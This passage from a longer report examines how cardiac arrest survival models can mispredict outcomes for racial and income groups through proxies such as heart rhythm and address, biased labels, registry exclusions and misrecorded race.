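| Actual survival after CPR | 14% | 11% |
| Survivors the model predicts, of all 1,000 | 97 | 92 |
| Actual survivors, of all 1,000 | 103 | 85 |

The prediction is too low for White patients and too high for Black or Hispanic patients. The predicted and actual totals match across all 2,000 patients, so an overall calibration check would not reveal these errors. A model that included race would accurately predict 14% and 11%, but it would present the poorer care as though it were part of a Black or Hispanic patient's prognosis.

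The same data would arise if care were equal but the Black or Hispanic patients had more unrecorded heart or kidney disease, so survival labels don't show which explanation is right. In the second case, 11% would be a fair estimate of what good care could achieve for them.

The 110,054 witnessed arrests used to calculate the CPR rates also give an idea of how large such errors are in practice. The odds ratios in the table compare Black and Hispanic patients with White patients. The first set adjusts for age, sex, year, cause and how urban the area was, and the second also adjusts for bystander CPR and first heart rhythm.

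| | White | Black or Hispanic | Odds ratio, before CPR and rhythm | Odds ratio, after CPR and rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survived, arrest at home | 12.5% | 11.0% | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Survived, arrest in public | 31.5% | 22.6% | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Good brain function, arrest at home | 10.3% | 7.1% | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Good brain function, arrest in public | 28.9% | 17.5% | 0.51 | 0.60 |

A model with these predictors but without race would miss whatever gap remains in the last column. If a White patient has a 31.5% chance of surviving an arrest in public, an odds ratio of 0.72 corresponds to about a 25% chance for an otherwise similar Black or Hispanic patient, and the model would give both the same figure, somewhere in between. The remaining gap is wider for good brain function than for survival, so the size of the error depends on which outcome the model predicts. Unrecorded illness could explain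 part of the gap, and so could weaker or later CPR, which a yes-or-no entry doesn't show.

### Labels that reflect earlier predictions

Doctors' expectations can also cause deaths that models are then trained on. The Pittsburgh study *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* followed 2,391 comatose patients. Doctors limited or withdrew treatment for 1,431 who then died, and outside experts thought 913 of them had had some chance of recovery. About 9 of the 913 would have lived if that chance averaged 1%, and about 91 if it averaged 10%. A model trained on these records would treat all 913 as patients who could not survive.

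If doctors withdraw treatment less often from Black and Hispanic patients after cardiac arrest, as they do after severe head injury, then more of the deaths among White patients reflect a decision to stop treatment. Outcome labels would then understate how many White patients could have survived, and models trained on them could be too pessimistic about White patients. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

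A model can have the same effect once crews act on it. In the version of the example where both groups survive at 14% with CPR and 7% without it, suppose crews start to make less effort for anyone whose predicted survival is below 10%, and survival without CPR drops to 4%. About 34 more people die, 18 of them Black or Hispanic and 16 White. But the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.66, because the patients it gave low predictions now do worse.

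More generally, van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that the AUROC can't fall if clinicians used to treat everyone, the treatment helps everyone, and a model leads them to treat only patients with good predictions. Their proof covers a simplified case with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and one treatment. A calibration check would reveal the harm at first, because the model would still predict 7% survival where 4% survive. But if the developers then retrain the model on the new records, it will predict 4%, and the check will no longer show the harm.

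### The first heart rhythm

A proxy is a predictor that carries information about something outside the model, such as race or quality of care. The first heart rhythm is the most important proxy here because it is the strongest predictor of survival and depends partly on how long the patient waited for care.

Reinier, Holmstrom and colleagues, in *Bystander CPR Maintains Shockable Rhythm in Sudden Cardiac Arrest*, examined 1,748 bystander-witnessed arrests around Portland, Oregon, between 2002 and 2018. Among patients who had received bystander CPR, about 60% were in a shockable rhythm, whether the ambulance took less than 3 minutes or at least 12. Among those who had not, the share fell from 70% with the fastest ambulances to 44% with the slowest. Two people with equally healthy hearts can therefore have different recorded rhythms because only one had a neighbour who knew CPR.

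The evidence on whether bystander CPR affects the odds of a shockable rhythm is mixed. In 599 witnessed arrests in North Carolina in the first half of 2012, each extra minute before the ambulance arrived was associated with 8% lower odds of a shockable rhythm, but bystander CPR made no detectable difference.

Even if the Portland figures show the true effect of CPR, unequal bystander CPR explains little of the racial difference in rhythm. At the longest waits, CPR raised the share of patients with a shockable rhythm by 16 percentage points. Black and Hispanic patients were 9 points less likely to receive it at home, which would lower their shockable share by only about 1.4 points. The observed gaps are much larger. The shockable share differed by about 7 points between the White and Black areas of Chicago, and in the North Carolina data, White patients had 1.86 times the odds of a shockable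 rhythm after adjustment for ambulance response time.

The rest of the gap must come from illness or from unrecorded time, such as the delay between the collapse and the 911 call. That delay can be long when nobody sees the collapse. In the 2024 CARES data, 28.8% of bystander-witnessed arrests had a shockable rhythm, compared with 10.2% of unwitnessed arrests.

Including rhythm in a model also doesn't remove the effect of delay, because a late shock is less likely to work even if the patient is still in ventricular fibrillation.

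### Response time

CARES measures response time from the 911 call to arrival on the scene, using times from 911 centres. The measured interval usually ends when the vehicle stops, but the crew may still have to find the right entrance, wait for a lift and carry equipment down a corridor. In the Swedish registry that Al-Dury and colleagues used, the interval runs from dispatch to arrival at the patient's side, so a model built on one country's response times doesn't transfer directly to the other's.

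*Cardiac Arrest Occurring in High-Rise Buildings* (Han, Yeo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 23 studies. All five that measured the time from the crew's arrival at the scene to its arrival at the patient's side found that it was longer in high-rise buildings. In one study, 4.2% of patients below the third floor left hospital alive, compared with 2.6% of those on the third floor or higher. These figures are unadjusted, and people who live on upper floors may differ in other ways. A South Korean study of cardiac arrests at home found the opposite pattern for restarting the heart.

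Suppose an ambulance takes 8 minutes to reach each of two buildings, but the crew needs 3 more minutes to reach a patient on the twelfth floor. A model would treat the two waits as equal. At the Dutch rate, where the relative chance of survival is 6% lower with each added minute, the upstairs patient's chance would be about 17% lower.

Whether this creates a difference between groups depends on who lives in tall buildings, which varies by city. In a Paris study in the review, the number of floors affected response times especially strongly in the most deprived areas, and crews restarted the heart significantly less often only in those areas. American data on this are lacking, but an agency could collect its own if crews logged when they reached the patient.

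### Address, hospital and ambulance agency

Whether a patient collapsed at home or in public is almost useless for predicting race. In the CARES study of witnessed arrests, 78% of Black and Hispanic patients and 76% of White patients were at home. The address is far more predictive of race because it identifies the census tract.

In the same study, Black and Hispanic people made up 69% of the patients who collapsed in majority Black or Hispanic tracts, 23% in integrated tracts and 6% in tracts that were more than 80% White. Guessing each patient's group from the type of tract alone would be right about 79% of the time, compared with 68% for guessing that everyone was White. A model with the tract as a predictor can therefore partly reconstruct race without a race variable. It could also capture income, since 38% of the Black and Hispanic patients and 12% of the White patients collapsed in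 low-income tracts.

Proxies based on larger areas can be much weaker. *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction* (Yang, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) linked intensive-care records from one Boston hospital to community data on income, education, transport and health. Many of these measures correlated only weakly with the patients' race. Adding them did not improve predictions overall, though it improved calibration and fairness for some subgroups. The researchers used county-level data to protect privacy, but counties mix rich and poor neighbourhoods, and all the patients lived in one fairly affluent state. The weak correlations are therefore little evidence about census tracts or full postcodes.

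Hospitals can be strong proxies too, since a tenth of them treated nearly half of the Hispanic patients in the national study of temperature control. A model that includes the hospital or ambulance agency will pick up both the quality of its care and the kind of patients it receives. This may be harmless when a hospital uses the model for its own planning, because its patients will get that hospital's care. It matters more if the prediction helps decide who gets treatment, because patients at a hospital with poor care would then appear less worth treating.

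A model may still be able to reconstruct obvious proxies after they are deleted. *Write It Like You See It*, a 2022 study of clinical notes, found that models could infer a patient's race from what nurses had written. The researchers also ran a simulation that paired real notes with invented treatment decisions biased against Black patients. Models trained on those decisions made biased recommendations, even though the researchers had removed explicit mentions of race from the notes. Ambulance reports and 911 call transcripts are also free text, but the size of the effect may differ.

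### Drugs and other treatment

The drugs a patient receives during resuscitation depend on the crew's decisions. Crews repeat adrenaline every few minutes until the heart restarts or they end the resuscitation, so patients who get many doses are mostly those whose hearts did not restart quickly. A model would link more doses to a lower chance of survival, even if the drug did no harm.

The link between dose count and survival could mislead a model in either direction. Crews in the large CPR trial gave Black patients fewer doses despite working on them for longer. A model trained mainly on White patients would associate the lower count with a shorter, more hopeful resuscitation and overestimate Black patients' chance of survival. If instead a crew gave fewer doses because it had already judged the case hopeless, the low count would indicate a poor prognosis.

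The Swedish team tried to avoid this by predicting survival as of the ambulance's arrival, before the crew gave drugs or inserted a breathing tube. But the model's 16 predictors still included some of the crew's own decisions, such as whether to give a shock. Among patients with a shockable rhythm, the time to the first shock was the most important predictor, and whether they received a shock was the third.

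Drugs are also an optional field in CARES, as are the estimated time of the arrest and the time of the first CPR. If some agencies fill in these fields and others don't, a blank entry is a clue about the agency and therefore about the patients it serves. Times are often missing even in Sweden, where every ambulance service reports. The interval from collapse to emergency call was missing for 39.8% of patients and the time to CPR for 18.1%. Al-Dury and colleagues filled many such gaps with statistical estimates.

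Analysts can test some of these proxies with registry data, but every test has a limit.

| Predictor | What an analyst can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander CPR | Whether predicted and actual survival agree after CPR in each group | How well the bystander did it and, often, when it began |
| First rhythm | Whether groups differ when a 911 responder saw the collapse, so that there was no wait | How long an unwitnessed patient had been down |
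| Response time | The delay from kerb to patient, if crews log both times | The delay before anyone called |
| Address or postcode | How well it predicts recorded race, and how much predictions change without it | Whether its effect comes from local care or from residents' health |
| Hospital or agency | Whether groups differ within the same hospital or agency | The effect of the hospital when nearly all its patients come from one group |
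| Drugs | Whether crews give similar patients different doses, where agencies record them | Why the crew chose the dose |

### Health spending as a measure of illness

A well-known biased algorithm in American healthcare had a different fault in its label. Health systems used commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Science* that the software predicted future health costs, which its users took as a measure of need. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) explains that Black patients with a similar burden of illness cost less because they had less access to care. When Obermeyer's team trained a model on a direct measure of health instead, the gap shrank.

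*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) defines label bias as a systematic mismatch between what developers want to predict and what the label records, where the mismatch differs between groups. Diagnoses, like costs, can have this bias. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicts whether a doctor has ever told someone that they have diabetes. If people in minority groups see doctors less often, more of their diabetes goes undiagnosed, and the model will underestimate their risk of the disease even if it predicts diagnoses accurately.

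Death is easier to measure accurately than need, but unequal care can still bias a survival label, depending on what the model is meant to predict. Recorded survival is the right label for a hospital that wants to know how many of its patients will survive under its present care. For a crew that wants to know whether a patient could survive with good care, it is only a proxy, and it understates the chances of groups that received worse care.

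Labels for brain function can also contain measurement error if hospitals score only some of their patients, as seems to have happened in Houston.

Researchers still use the health-spending case to test new methods. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) uses the public version of its data to search for groups of patients whose illness a care-management score mispredicts. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) tested whether a model that must predict future costs would do better with fewer predictors. They trained one model on 150 predictors, including past spending, age, sex and race, and another on the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients.

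Adding information worsened the predictions of illness because it improved the predictions of cost. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, adding a predictor worsens predictions of the true outcome if, among patients with the same values for the other predictors, it is associated with a higher recorded label but a lower true outcome, or the reverse.

Using postcode as a predictor might break this rule in cardiac arrest. Suppose crews find two patients in a shockable rhythm, one in a district where help arrives slowly and one where it arrives quickly. The patient who waited longer without losing that rhythm probably had the stronger heart at collapse, and so might have had the better chance of survival with prompt care. But recorded survival is lower in the slow district, so a model that includes postcode would give that patient a lower predicted chance of survival.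 That lower prediction may be right from the crew's arrival onwards, because the long wait has also deprived the brain of oxygen. The rule can't settle this, since nobody observes how patients would have done with better care.

*RISED* (2026), a framework for checking medical models before use, sets conditions for any measure of need that an auditor compares with a model's scores. The measure must not derive from the training label, must come from outside the model's data, and must be one that a clinician would accept as tracking need rather than use of services. If no measure qualifies, the framework treats the comparison as information only, not as a failure. Cardiac arrest has no obvious measure that meets these conditions. Expert reviews like the Pittsburgh one come closest, but they cover only patients who reached hospital, and the experts often judged patients whose treatment others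 had stopped.

Forecasts of where cardiac arrests will happen resemble the health-spending case more closely than survival models do. Forecast developers want to predict all arrests but count only the ones that crews treated. In a neighbourhood where people call late or not at all, more patients will be dead before a crew can treat them, so the forecast will be too low.

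## Who the registries leave out and how they record race

Arrests that crews don't treat are missing from both survival data and forecasts. CARES counts an arrest only if a 911 responder gave CPR or a shock, or if a bystander's AED delivered a shock before responders arrived. It excludes patients with rigor mortis, decomposition or unsurvivable injuries, and those with a valid do-not-resuscitate order. A patient whom nobody finds for hours is therefore left out of the data, and a community where people often call late can have a higher recorded survival rate than it would if these deaths were counted.

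The definition also excludes people who regained a pulse after bystander CPR alone. Some of them may never have been in cardiac arrest, but leaving out those who were makes bystander CPR look less effective than it is.

### How selection changes a comparison

In this invented example, two groups of 1,000 patients are identical when crews reach them. In group B, crews do not attempt resuscitation on 100 patients with a 3% chance of survival, whom they would have treated in group A. They also stop resuscitation at the scene less often than in group A, so they take more patients with no chance of survival to hospital.

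| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests attended | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Resuscitation attempted | 600 | 500 |
| Taken to hospital | 360 | 380 |
| Survived | 60 | 57 |
| Survival among all attended | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| Survival among attempted | 10.0% | 11.4% |
| Survival among those taken to hospital | 16.7% | 15.0% |

Three people in group B died who could have lived, yet group B would have a higher survival rate than group A in a registry of attempted resuscitations. Among patients taken to hospital, group B has the lower survival rate, and about half of that gap exists only because crews transported extra patients.

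CARES can't show whether crews attempt resuscitation at different rates in different racial groups, because it holds no records of untreated patients. Bray and colleagues ask registries to count the arrests that crews attended without attempting resuscitation, and to give the reason: a do-not-resuscitate order, obvious death or signs of circulation. Those totals could be used to compare agencies, but not patients within an agency. Records of untreated patients also tend to be poor. In an Australian study, *Sex Differences in Incidence and Outcome of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, data on bystander CPR were missing for 63% of untreated patients.

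There is better evidence that agencies in mostly Black and Hispanic areas stopped resuscitation at the scene less often than agencies in mostly White areas. A cohort of transported patients will therefore include more people from mostly Black and Hispanic areas who had little chance of survival.

Restricting the data to transported patients also raises the survival rate that a model learns. CARES's *Utstein Survival Report* for 2025 includes 53,268 arrests witnessed by bystanders, and crews pronounced 17,431 of those patients dead at the scene. Survival was 16.1% among all the witnessed patients and 23.9% when those pronounced dead at the scene are excluded. For patients in asystole, the same exclusion raises survival from 3.9% to 7.4%, because it removes nearly half of them. When a crew has just found a patient in asystole, a model trained on transported patients would predict almost twice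 the actual survival rate.

Models of hospital care often include only patients who regained a pulse. CARES recorded sustained return of spontaneous circulation (ROSC) for 28.1% of the 1,266,616 patients in its 2013–2025 data. ROSC status also doesn't reliably identify patients who were admitted to hospital. Among infants under one, CARES recorded sustained ROSC for 1,737 but hospital admission for 2,678, so selecting on ROSC would exclude at least a third of the admitted infants.

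### Missing arrests and incomplete records

Some arrests that meet a registry's definition are never entered in it. The US Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion (ODPHP), in *Cardiac Arrest Registry to Enhance Survival (CARES)*, warns that missing cases could bias the data, although agencies have to confirm that they have entered every case. *Case completeness in the Norwegian Cardiac Arrest Registry* describes an audit in which staff searched hospital and death records for missing patients and found that the registry was already 96% complete. Adding the missing patients raised the number of out-of-hospital arrests from 57 to 59 per 100,000 people a year and the number of survivors from 7.3 to 7.9, so the missing patients had survived more often than the registered ones.

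The US national report includes only agencies that supplied a full calendar year of data and lost track of fewer than 1% of their patients (CARES), so whole agencies can be missing. If agencies with little money for record-keeping miss these requirements more often, the data will make national care look better than it is.

Researchers then often drop patients with incomplete records. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity*, tested how this affects models that predict type 2 diabetes. They compared health records with insurance claims for 24,043 patients, mostly in Florida, and found that only about a quarter had at least 20% of their visits in the health records. Models trained on that quarter fitted the other patients worse, and the racial differences in performance depended on which patients the researchers used. Keeping only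 patients with fuller records raised the Hispanic share of the sample from 13.6% to 21.5% and lowered the White share from 59.7% to 47.0%.

### How often the recorded race is right

Race and ethnicity in CARES come from the ambulance agency, and hospitals do not correct them. According to *Does Single Dose Epinephrine Improve Outcomes for Patients with Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, which used CARES data, responders relied on the patient or family, a driver's licence or their own impression. The Resuscitation Outcomes Consortium also drew on health records (*Evaluation of Use of Epinephrine and Time to First Dose and Outcomes*). In its data, patients who lived long enough to have a hospital record may be more likely to have a recorded race, which would link missing race to survival.

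*Race and ethnicity data in the cardiac arrest registry to enhance survival* (Chan, Merritt and colleagues, 2022) compared race entries in CARES with those in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, where patients or their families report race. The study linked records for 26,875 patients aged 65 or over who had survived to hospital admission between 2013 and 2019. Where CARES had an entry, it matched Medicare's for 93.4% of patients recorded as White, 89.1% of those recorded as Black, 74.6% of Hispanic patients, 69.6% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients and 37.8% of Native American patients.

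Their counts also show what CARES recorded for patients of each group in Medicare.

| Race or ethnicity in Medicare | Patients | Same in CARES | Different in CARES | Unknown in CARES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18,043 | 74.0% | 4.0% | 22.0% |
| Black | 5,227 | 81.3% | 6.9% | 11.8% |
| Hispanic | 1,714 | 52.8% | 22.4% | 24.8% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,171 | 45.2% | 12.9% | 41.9% |
| Native American | 137 | 24.8% | 37.2% | 38.0% |

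A study that relies on the CARES entry would therefore place only a quarter of these Native American patients in the right group. But some of the disagreement between CARES and Medicare must come from errors in Medicare's own records. The race that nursing home residents gave at intake differed from their Medicare record for 1% of White, 4% of Black, 28% of Hispanic and 46% of Native American residents.

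If errors in recorded race are unrelated to care, they make racial gaps look smaller. Counting only cases where these patients were confused with White patients, a true 10-point gap would appear as about 9 points for Black patients, 8 for Hispanic patients and 6 for Native American patients. The comparison of Black and White patients, which provides most of the American evidence, is the least affected. Accuracy may be lower among patients who died at the scene with no relative present, whom the Medicare check could not include. Chan and colleagues expect little difference, because crews assign race in either case.

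### Weighting for patients with no recorded race

The CARES study of 110,054 witnessed arrests excluded another 30,244, about 22% of the arrests that met its other criteria, because the patient's race was unknown. The researchers compensated with inverse probability weighting, which uses other facts about the arrest to estimate each patient's probability of having a recorded race. Each patient whose race was recorded is then weighted by 1 divided by that probability.

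Suppose two agencies each treat 100 patients, but the first records race for 80 and the second for 50. Each of the 80 counts as 1.25 patients and each of the 50 counts as 2, so both agencies again contribute 100.

The method assumes that patients with and without a recorded race are alike once those other facts are the same. That would be false if, for example, crews left race blank when they could not talk to the family, and those families were also less likely to have received telephone CPR instructions. The registry doesn't record how well the crew and the family understood each other, so its weights could not correct for this.

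Patients with unknown race were less often Black than those with a recorded race (10.7% versus 22.6% in the Medicare comparison). Chan and colleagues attribute most of the missing entries to agencies that chose not to report race. If so, weighting by agency or place would be a reasonable remedy. They add that crews may find it harder to assign race to Hispanic and Asian patients, and weighting by agency would not be enough for those patients. A later CARES guide lists race and ethnicity as mandatory, and by 2025 the share of unknown entries had fallen to 11.4%.

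Missing race data are unlikely to explain the gap in bystander CPR. If the 30,244 patients with no recorded race had the same racial mix as those in the Medicare check, about 5,500 of them were Black or Hispanic. Even if all 5,500 had received bystander CPR, the rate for Black and Hispanic patients overall would rise only from 40.1% to 48.1%, compared with 50.4% for White patients. The gap would close only if White patients with no recorded race had also received CPR much less often than those whose race was recorded. Missing data could more easily explain smaller differences, such as those in survival within one type of neighbourhood.

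### A cohort with mostly unknown race

Missing race is a bigger problem in a published fairness check of a model that predicts ROSC. In *seeBias*, Ning, Ma and colleagues (2025) built the model to demonstrate their software for auditing predictions. They used the Resuscitation Outcomes Consortium's registry data on 58,648 adults whom crews had resuscitated and taken to hospital. They grouped everyone with multiple or unknown race as "Others" and tested the model on a random fifth of the cohort. The last column estimates how many patients from each group were in that fifth.

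| Group | Patients | Share of cohort | Achieved ROSC | Approximate number in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13,332 | 22.7% | 45.2% | 2,670 |
| Black | 5,986 | 10.2% | 33.0% | 1,200 |
| Hispanic | 1,521 | 2.6% | 40.0% | 300 |
| Asian | 839 | 1.4% | 58.6% | 170 |
| Others | 36,970 | 63.0% | 41.3% | 7,390 |

Patients recorded as "Others" may belong to any of the four named racial groups, so a good result for them doesn't show whether a model is fair across races. The comparison between named groups uses only the remaining 37% of patients, and nobody knows how they differ from the rest. With only about 170 Asian patients in the test set, chance alone could move their ROSC rate by about 7 percentage points either way. Their unusually high rate in the full cohort could also reflect which Asian patients had a recorded race.

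Bystander CPR was unknown for 57.1% of the cohort. The only other categories are CPR by laypeople and CPR by someone else, so "unknown" probably includes patients who received no CPR. If so, neither a model nor an auditor can distinguish them from patients whose CPR was not recorded. These limits apply to all the check's findings on the model's performance by race.

### Small groups and broad categories

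Researchers often merge or drop groups that are too small to analyse. The study of witnessed arrests excluded 4,018 Asian and 572 Native American patients. *Advanced Airway Practice Patterns and Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Outcomes*, a 2025 study of CARES data, reports results for Black patients, White patients and an "other" group that includes Asian and Native American patients.

Combining racial and ethnic groups makes an estimate more precise, but the estimate may not describe any of them accurately. In Houston, neurological outcomes were worse for Black patients than for White patients but about the same for Hispanic and White patients. A combined figure would have understated the gap for Black patients and suggested a gap for Hispanic patients where there was little or none. The study of witnessed arrests also combined Black and Hispanic patients, but separate analyses gave similar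 results. Where numbers are too small for separate analyses, it is more honest to report a wide confidence interval for each group than a narrow one for the groups combined.

### Income and race inferred from an address

Studies of income in CARES use the census tract's median income, not the patient's own. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a review of 17 American studies, Razzano (2026) treats such area measures as proxies for economic disadvantage, not as equivalents of household income.

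Tract income, used as a proxy, can understate the effect of a patient's own income. Suppose 12% of better-off patients and 8% of poorer patients survive, wherever they live. If 70% of patients in rich tracts and 30% in poor tracts are better off, survival is 10.8% in rich tracts and 9.2% in poor ones. The gap between tracts is then 1.6 points, although the gap between better-off and poorer patients is 4. But tract income also reflects local ambulances, hospitals and neighbours, which can affect a patient of any income, so the gap between tracts could instead be the larger one. The tract recorded is also where the patient collapsed, which for an arrest in public may be far from the patient's home.

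Researchers can also use a patient's address to estimate race. In the study of witnessed arrests, guessing from the type of tract is right for about 79% of patients, but the errors would shrink the measured gap in bystander CPR for arrests in public from 14.4 to 11.5 percentage points. Black and Hispanic patients counted as White would lower the White rate, and White patients counted as Black or Hispanic would raise the Black and Hispanic rate.

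More refined methods add the surname. They start with the racial mix of people who have that surname and update it with Bayes' rule:

P(race | surname, tract) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(tract | race)

Suppose 30% of people with a patient's surname are Black and 70% are White, and Black people are four times as likely as White people to live in the patient's tract. The odds that the patient is Black are then 30 × 4 to 70, a probability of 63%. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each race. It works better for groups with distinctive surnames than for Black and White Americans, who share many surnames.

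CARES collects names and addresses, so its staff could use them to estimate race and measure the errors against the Medicare data. An analyst should keep a 63% probability that a patient is Black instead of recording the patient as Black, but the estimate would still depend partly on the neighbourhood. It will be least reliable for Black patients in mostly White areas and White patients in mostly Black ones. Researchers need these patients to separate the effect of race from the effect of place.

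### Changing categories

The federal government has revised its standard for race and ethnicity data, Statistical Policy Directive 15, for the first time since 1997. The Data Equity Coalition's *State Advocacy Toolkit* (2026) lists seven minimum categories: White, Black, Asian, Hispanic, Native American, Pacific Islander (including Native Hawaiian), and a new one for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin. Federal agencies have until 2029 to adopt them. Under the older definitions, set out in a California Department of Education guide, people with origins in the Middle East or North Africa counted as White.

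Data sources will adopt the seven categories at different times. X12's *External Code Lists*, a set of standard codes for electronic records, has included them since August 2026, but CDC statistics on deaths in 2025 still use the older groups. A model trained on older records and audited on newer ones could therefore appear to perform differently for White patients only because the group has different members.

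The latest Utstein template includes age and sex but not race, ethnicity or income, even among its optional items. It suggests recording a detailed location, such as a census block, so that researchers can link arrests to population data. Registries can therefore follow the international standard in full and still be unable to compare patients by race. Gaps are common in registries that do collect race. In England, *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records* (Dean and Ruddle, 2026) examined 24 million emergency care records and found that the share with unknown ethnicity varied by age, type of organisation and type of visit.

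Bray and colleagues recommend that every study publish a table of its missing data and explain how it handled them. Of the studies they reviewed, 41% excluded patients with missing data, and another 38% did not report how they handled them.

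## Models that predict survival, and how they perform by racial group

Most published models of cardiac arrest outcomes rank patients fairly well, but few developers report whether their models perform equally well across racial or income groups. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Machine Learning for Patients With Cardiac Arrest*, reviewed 93 studies of arrests inside and outside hospital. On validation data, the pooled AUROC was 0.86 for good brain function, 0.85 for death and 0.77 for return of spontaneous circulation (ROSC). Of the 32 studies that predicted brain function after an out-of-hospital arrest, 25 used age as a predictor, 24 the heart rhythm, 18 the drugs given and 14 whether the patient had ROSC. Race is not on the review's list of common predictors, perhaps because many of the studies come from South Korea, China and Japan.

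Only 27% of the studies tested a model on patients from outside the original dataset. Wei and colleagues rated 76.9% of the 208 models as having a high risk of bias in the statistical analysis, and for 65.4% the developers inappropriately deleted patients with missing data. Missing data are more common in some agencies and some racial groups than in others, so a model that is accurate on complete records may be less accurate for the patients its developers dropped.

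### What the most accurate models already know

The Swedish Cardiac Arrest Risk Score (SCARS) has one of the highest reported accuracies. Hessulf, Bhatt and colleagues built it from 55,615 Swedish arrests and 393 candidate predictors (*Predicting survival and neurological outcome in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest using machine learning*, 2023). Two of the predictors were geographical and three were socioeconomic, from a national database that covers income, education and country of birth. The AUROC for 30-day survival was 0.97 with either all 393 predictors or the best ten.

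Much of that accuracy comes from the timing of the prediction. SCARS makes it when the patient reaches the emergency department, and its strongest predictors are whether the patient is conscious and has a pulse on arrival. Among the same patients, where the record was complete, 94.8% of survivors had a heartbeat on arrival, compared with 33.5% of those who died (Sultanian, Lundgren and colleagues, 2024, *Prediction of survival in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*). The AUROC of a yes-or-no predictor is 0.5 plus half the difference between those two shares, so heartbeat on arrival alone has an AUROC of 0.81.

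Hessulf and colleagues advise doctors not to use the model on patients whose hearts have restarted, because those patients should be admitted anyway. The Swedish figures imply that about 300 of the roughly 17,600 patients who arrived with no heartbeat survived (1.7%). The AUROC of 0.97 includes all the easier cases, so the model is probably less accurate among the patients it is meant for. Three hundred survivors are also very few to divide by income or country of birth.

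None of the 20 strongest predictors was geographical or socioeconomic, so income adds little to the prediction once a doctor knows whether the patient's heart is beating. Income could still affect survival, because if poorer patients waited longer for help, the delay would already show in their pulse and heart rhythm. The ranking also doesn't show whether SCARS is equally accurate for rich and poor patients, and Hessulf and colleagues did not report this.

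Sultanian and colleagues later rebuilt the model without the hospital unit or the patient's district. Their final version has eight predictors and an AUROC of 0.94. Versions with fewer than eight underestimated survival among patients whose chance was below 10%, the range in which doctors decide whether to stop. The team argues that the model needs no further validation in Sweden because it was trained on a nationwide registry. However, a model that is accurate on average nationwide can still underestimate survival for one group and overestimate it for another.

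Other high scores come from very few patients. In *Machine Learning Models for Survival and Neurological Outcome Prediction*, Cheng, Chiu and colleagues (2021) reported an AUROC of 0.956 for predicting good brain function among 1,071 patients at one Taiwanese hospital. Only 86 patients had that outcome, and the team kept a tenth of all patients for testing, so the test set would have contained about nine patients with good brain function. They call for validation in a more ethnically diverse population.

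Recent studies have tested models on new patients, but often on small samples. *Explainable machine learning for neurological outcome prediction in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest survivors* (2025) used 393 patients from a separate registry, and *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City* (Chang, Chou and Tsai, 2026) used 209 arrests in one Taiwanese city. Samples of that size can show whether a model works at all in a new place, but they are too small to show whether it works equally well for different groups there.

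### Place, income and race as predictors

Information about the neighbourhood can improve predictions, at least within one city. *Utilizing community level factors to improve prediction* (Harford, Darabi et al., 2022) matched 9,595 Chicago arrests in CARES to public data on crime, healthcare and the economy in the city's community areas. Adding these community variables to the registry data raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88, so the model wrongly ranked 12 in 100 pairs of patients with different outcomes, instead of 16.

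The AUROC doesn't show where the improvement comes from. Residents of some areas may be in worse health, or may get later CPR and go to worse hospitals. The variables may also simply identify the area. Chicago has 77 community areas, and at the city's rate of good outcomes, roughly 4%, each would have about five patients with good outcomes in the data. If the same areas appear in both the training and test data, the model can learn which areas had better outcomes without learning anything that applies in another city.

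Harford's team also calculated how much each variable contributed to the predictions. Good health measures raised predictions in the better-performing areas, and good community safety raised them in the worse-performing ones. The team plans to use the model to simulate interventions, which is risky because if safer areas also have better hospitals, a simulated fall in crime would raise predicted survival even if reducing crime had no effect on actual survival.

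A second Chicago model, from an overlapping team, predicts which patients hospitals choose for coronary angiography. Harford, Del Rios and colleagues (2022), in *A machine learning approach for modeling decisions*, trained a neural network on 957 patients who had reached a hospital ward alive and tested it on 600 others. Its AUROC was 0.91 for predicting who would get the procedure and 0.90 for predicting good brain function. The researchers then retrained it on data from the five hospitals with the best outcomes and applied it to patients at the five with the worst. Of 175 patients there who had not had angiography, the network selected 33 for it and predicted that 10 of them would have had a better outcome.

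Those 10 patients are weak evidence that angiography would have helped. Doctors tend to choose it for patients who already have better prospects, so the network learned the effect of that choice together with any effect of the procedure. The best and worst hospitals also both used angiography for 19.7% of patients (26 of 132 and 43 of 218, respectively), so the overall rate of angiography cannot explain why good brain function was nearly three times as common at the best hospitals (35.9% against 13.2%).

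Some American models include race so that regions with different patients can be compared. Abbott, Buckler and colleagues (2026), in *Population-based risk adjusted outcomes for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, built one model from CARES variables and another from Medicare insurance claims. The claims model uses age, sex, race and ethnicity, high cholesterol and a score for other illnesses. Among 202,406 Medicare patients, 34.7% of those with five or more recorded illnesses survived, compared with 3.2% of those with none. This is probably because patients who live longer in hospital receive more diagnoses, so the illness score partly reflects whether they survived. Hospitals that record fewer diagnoses would also appear to have patients with worse prospects.

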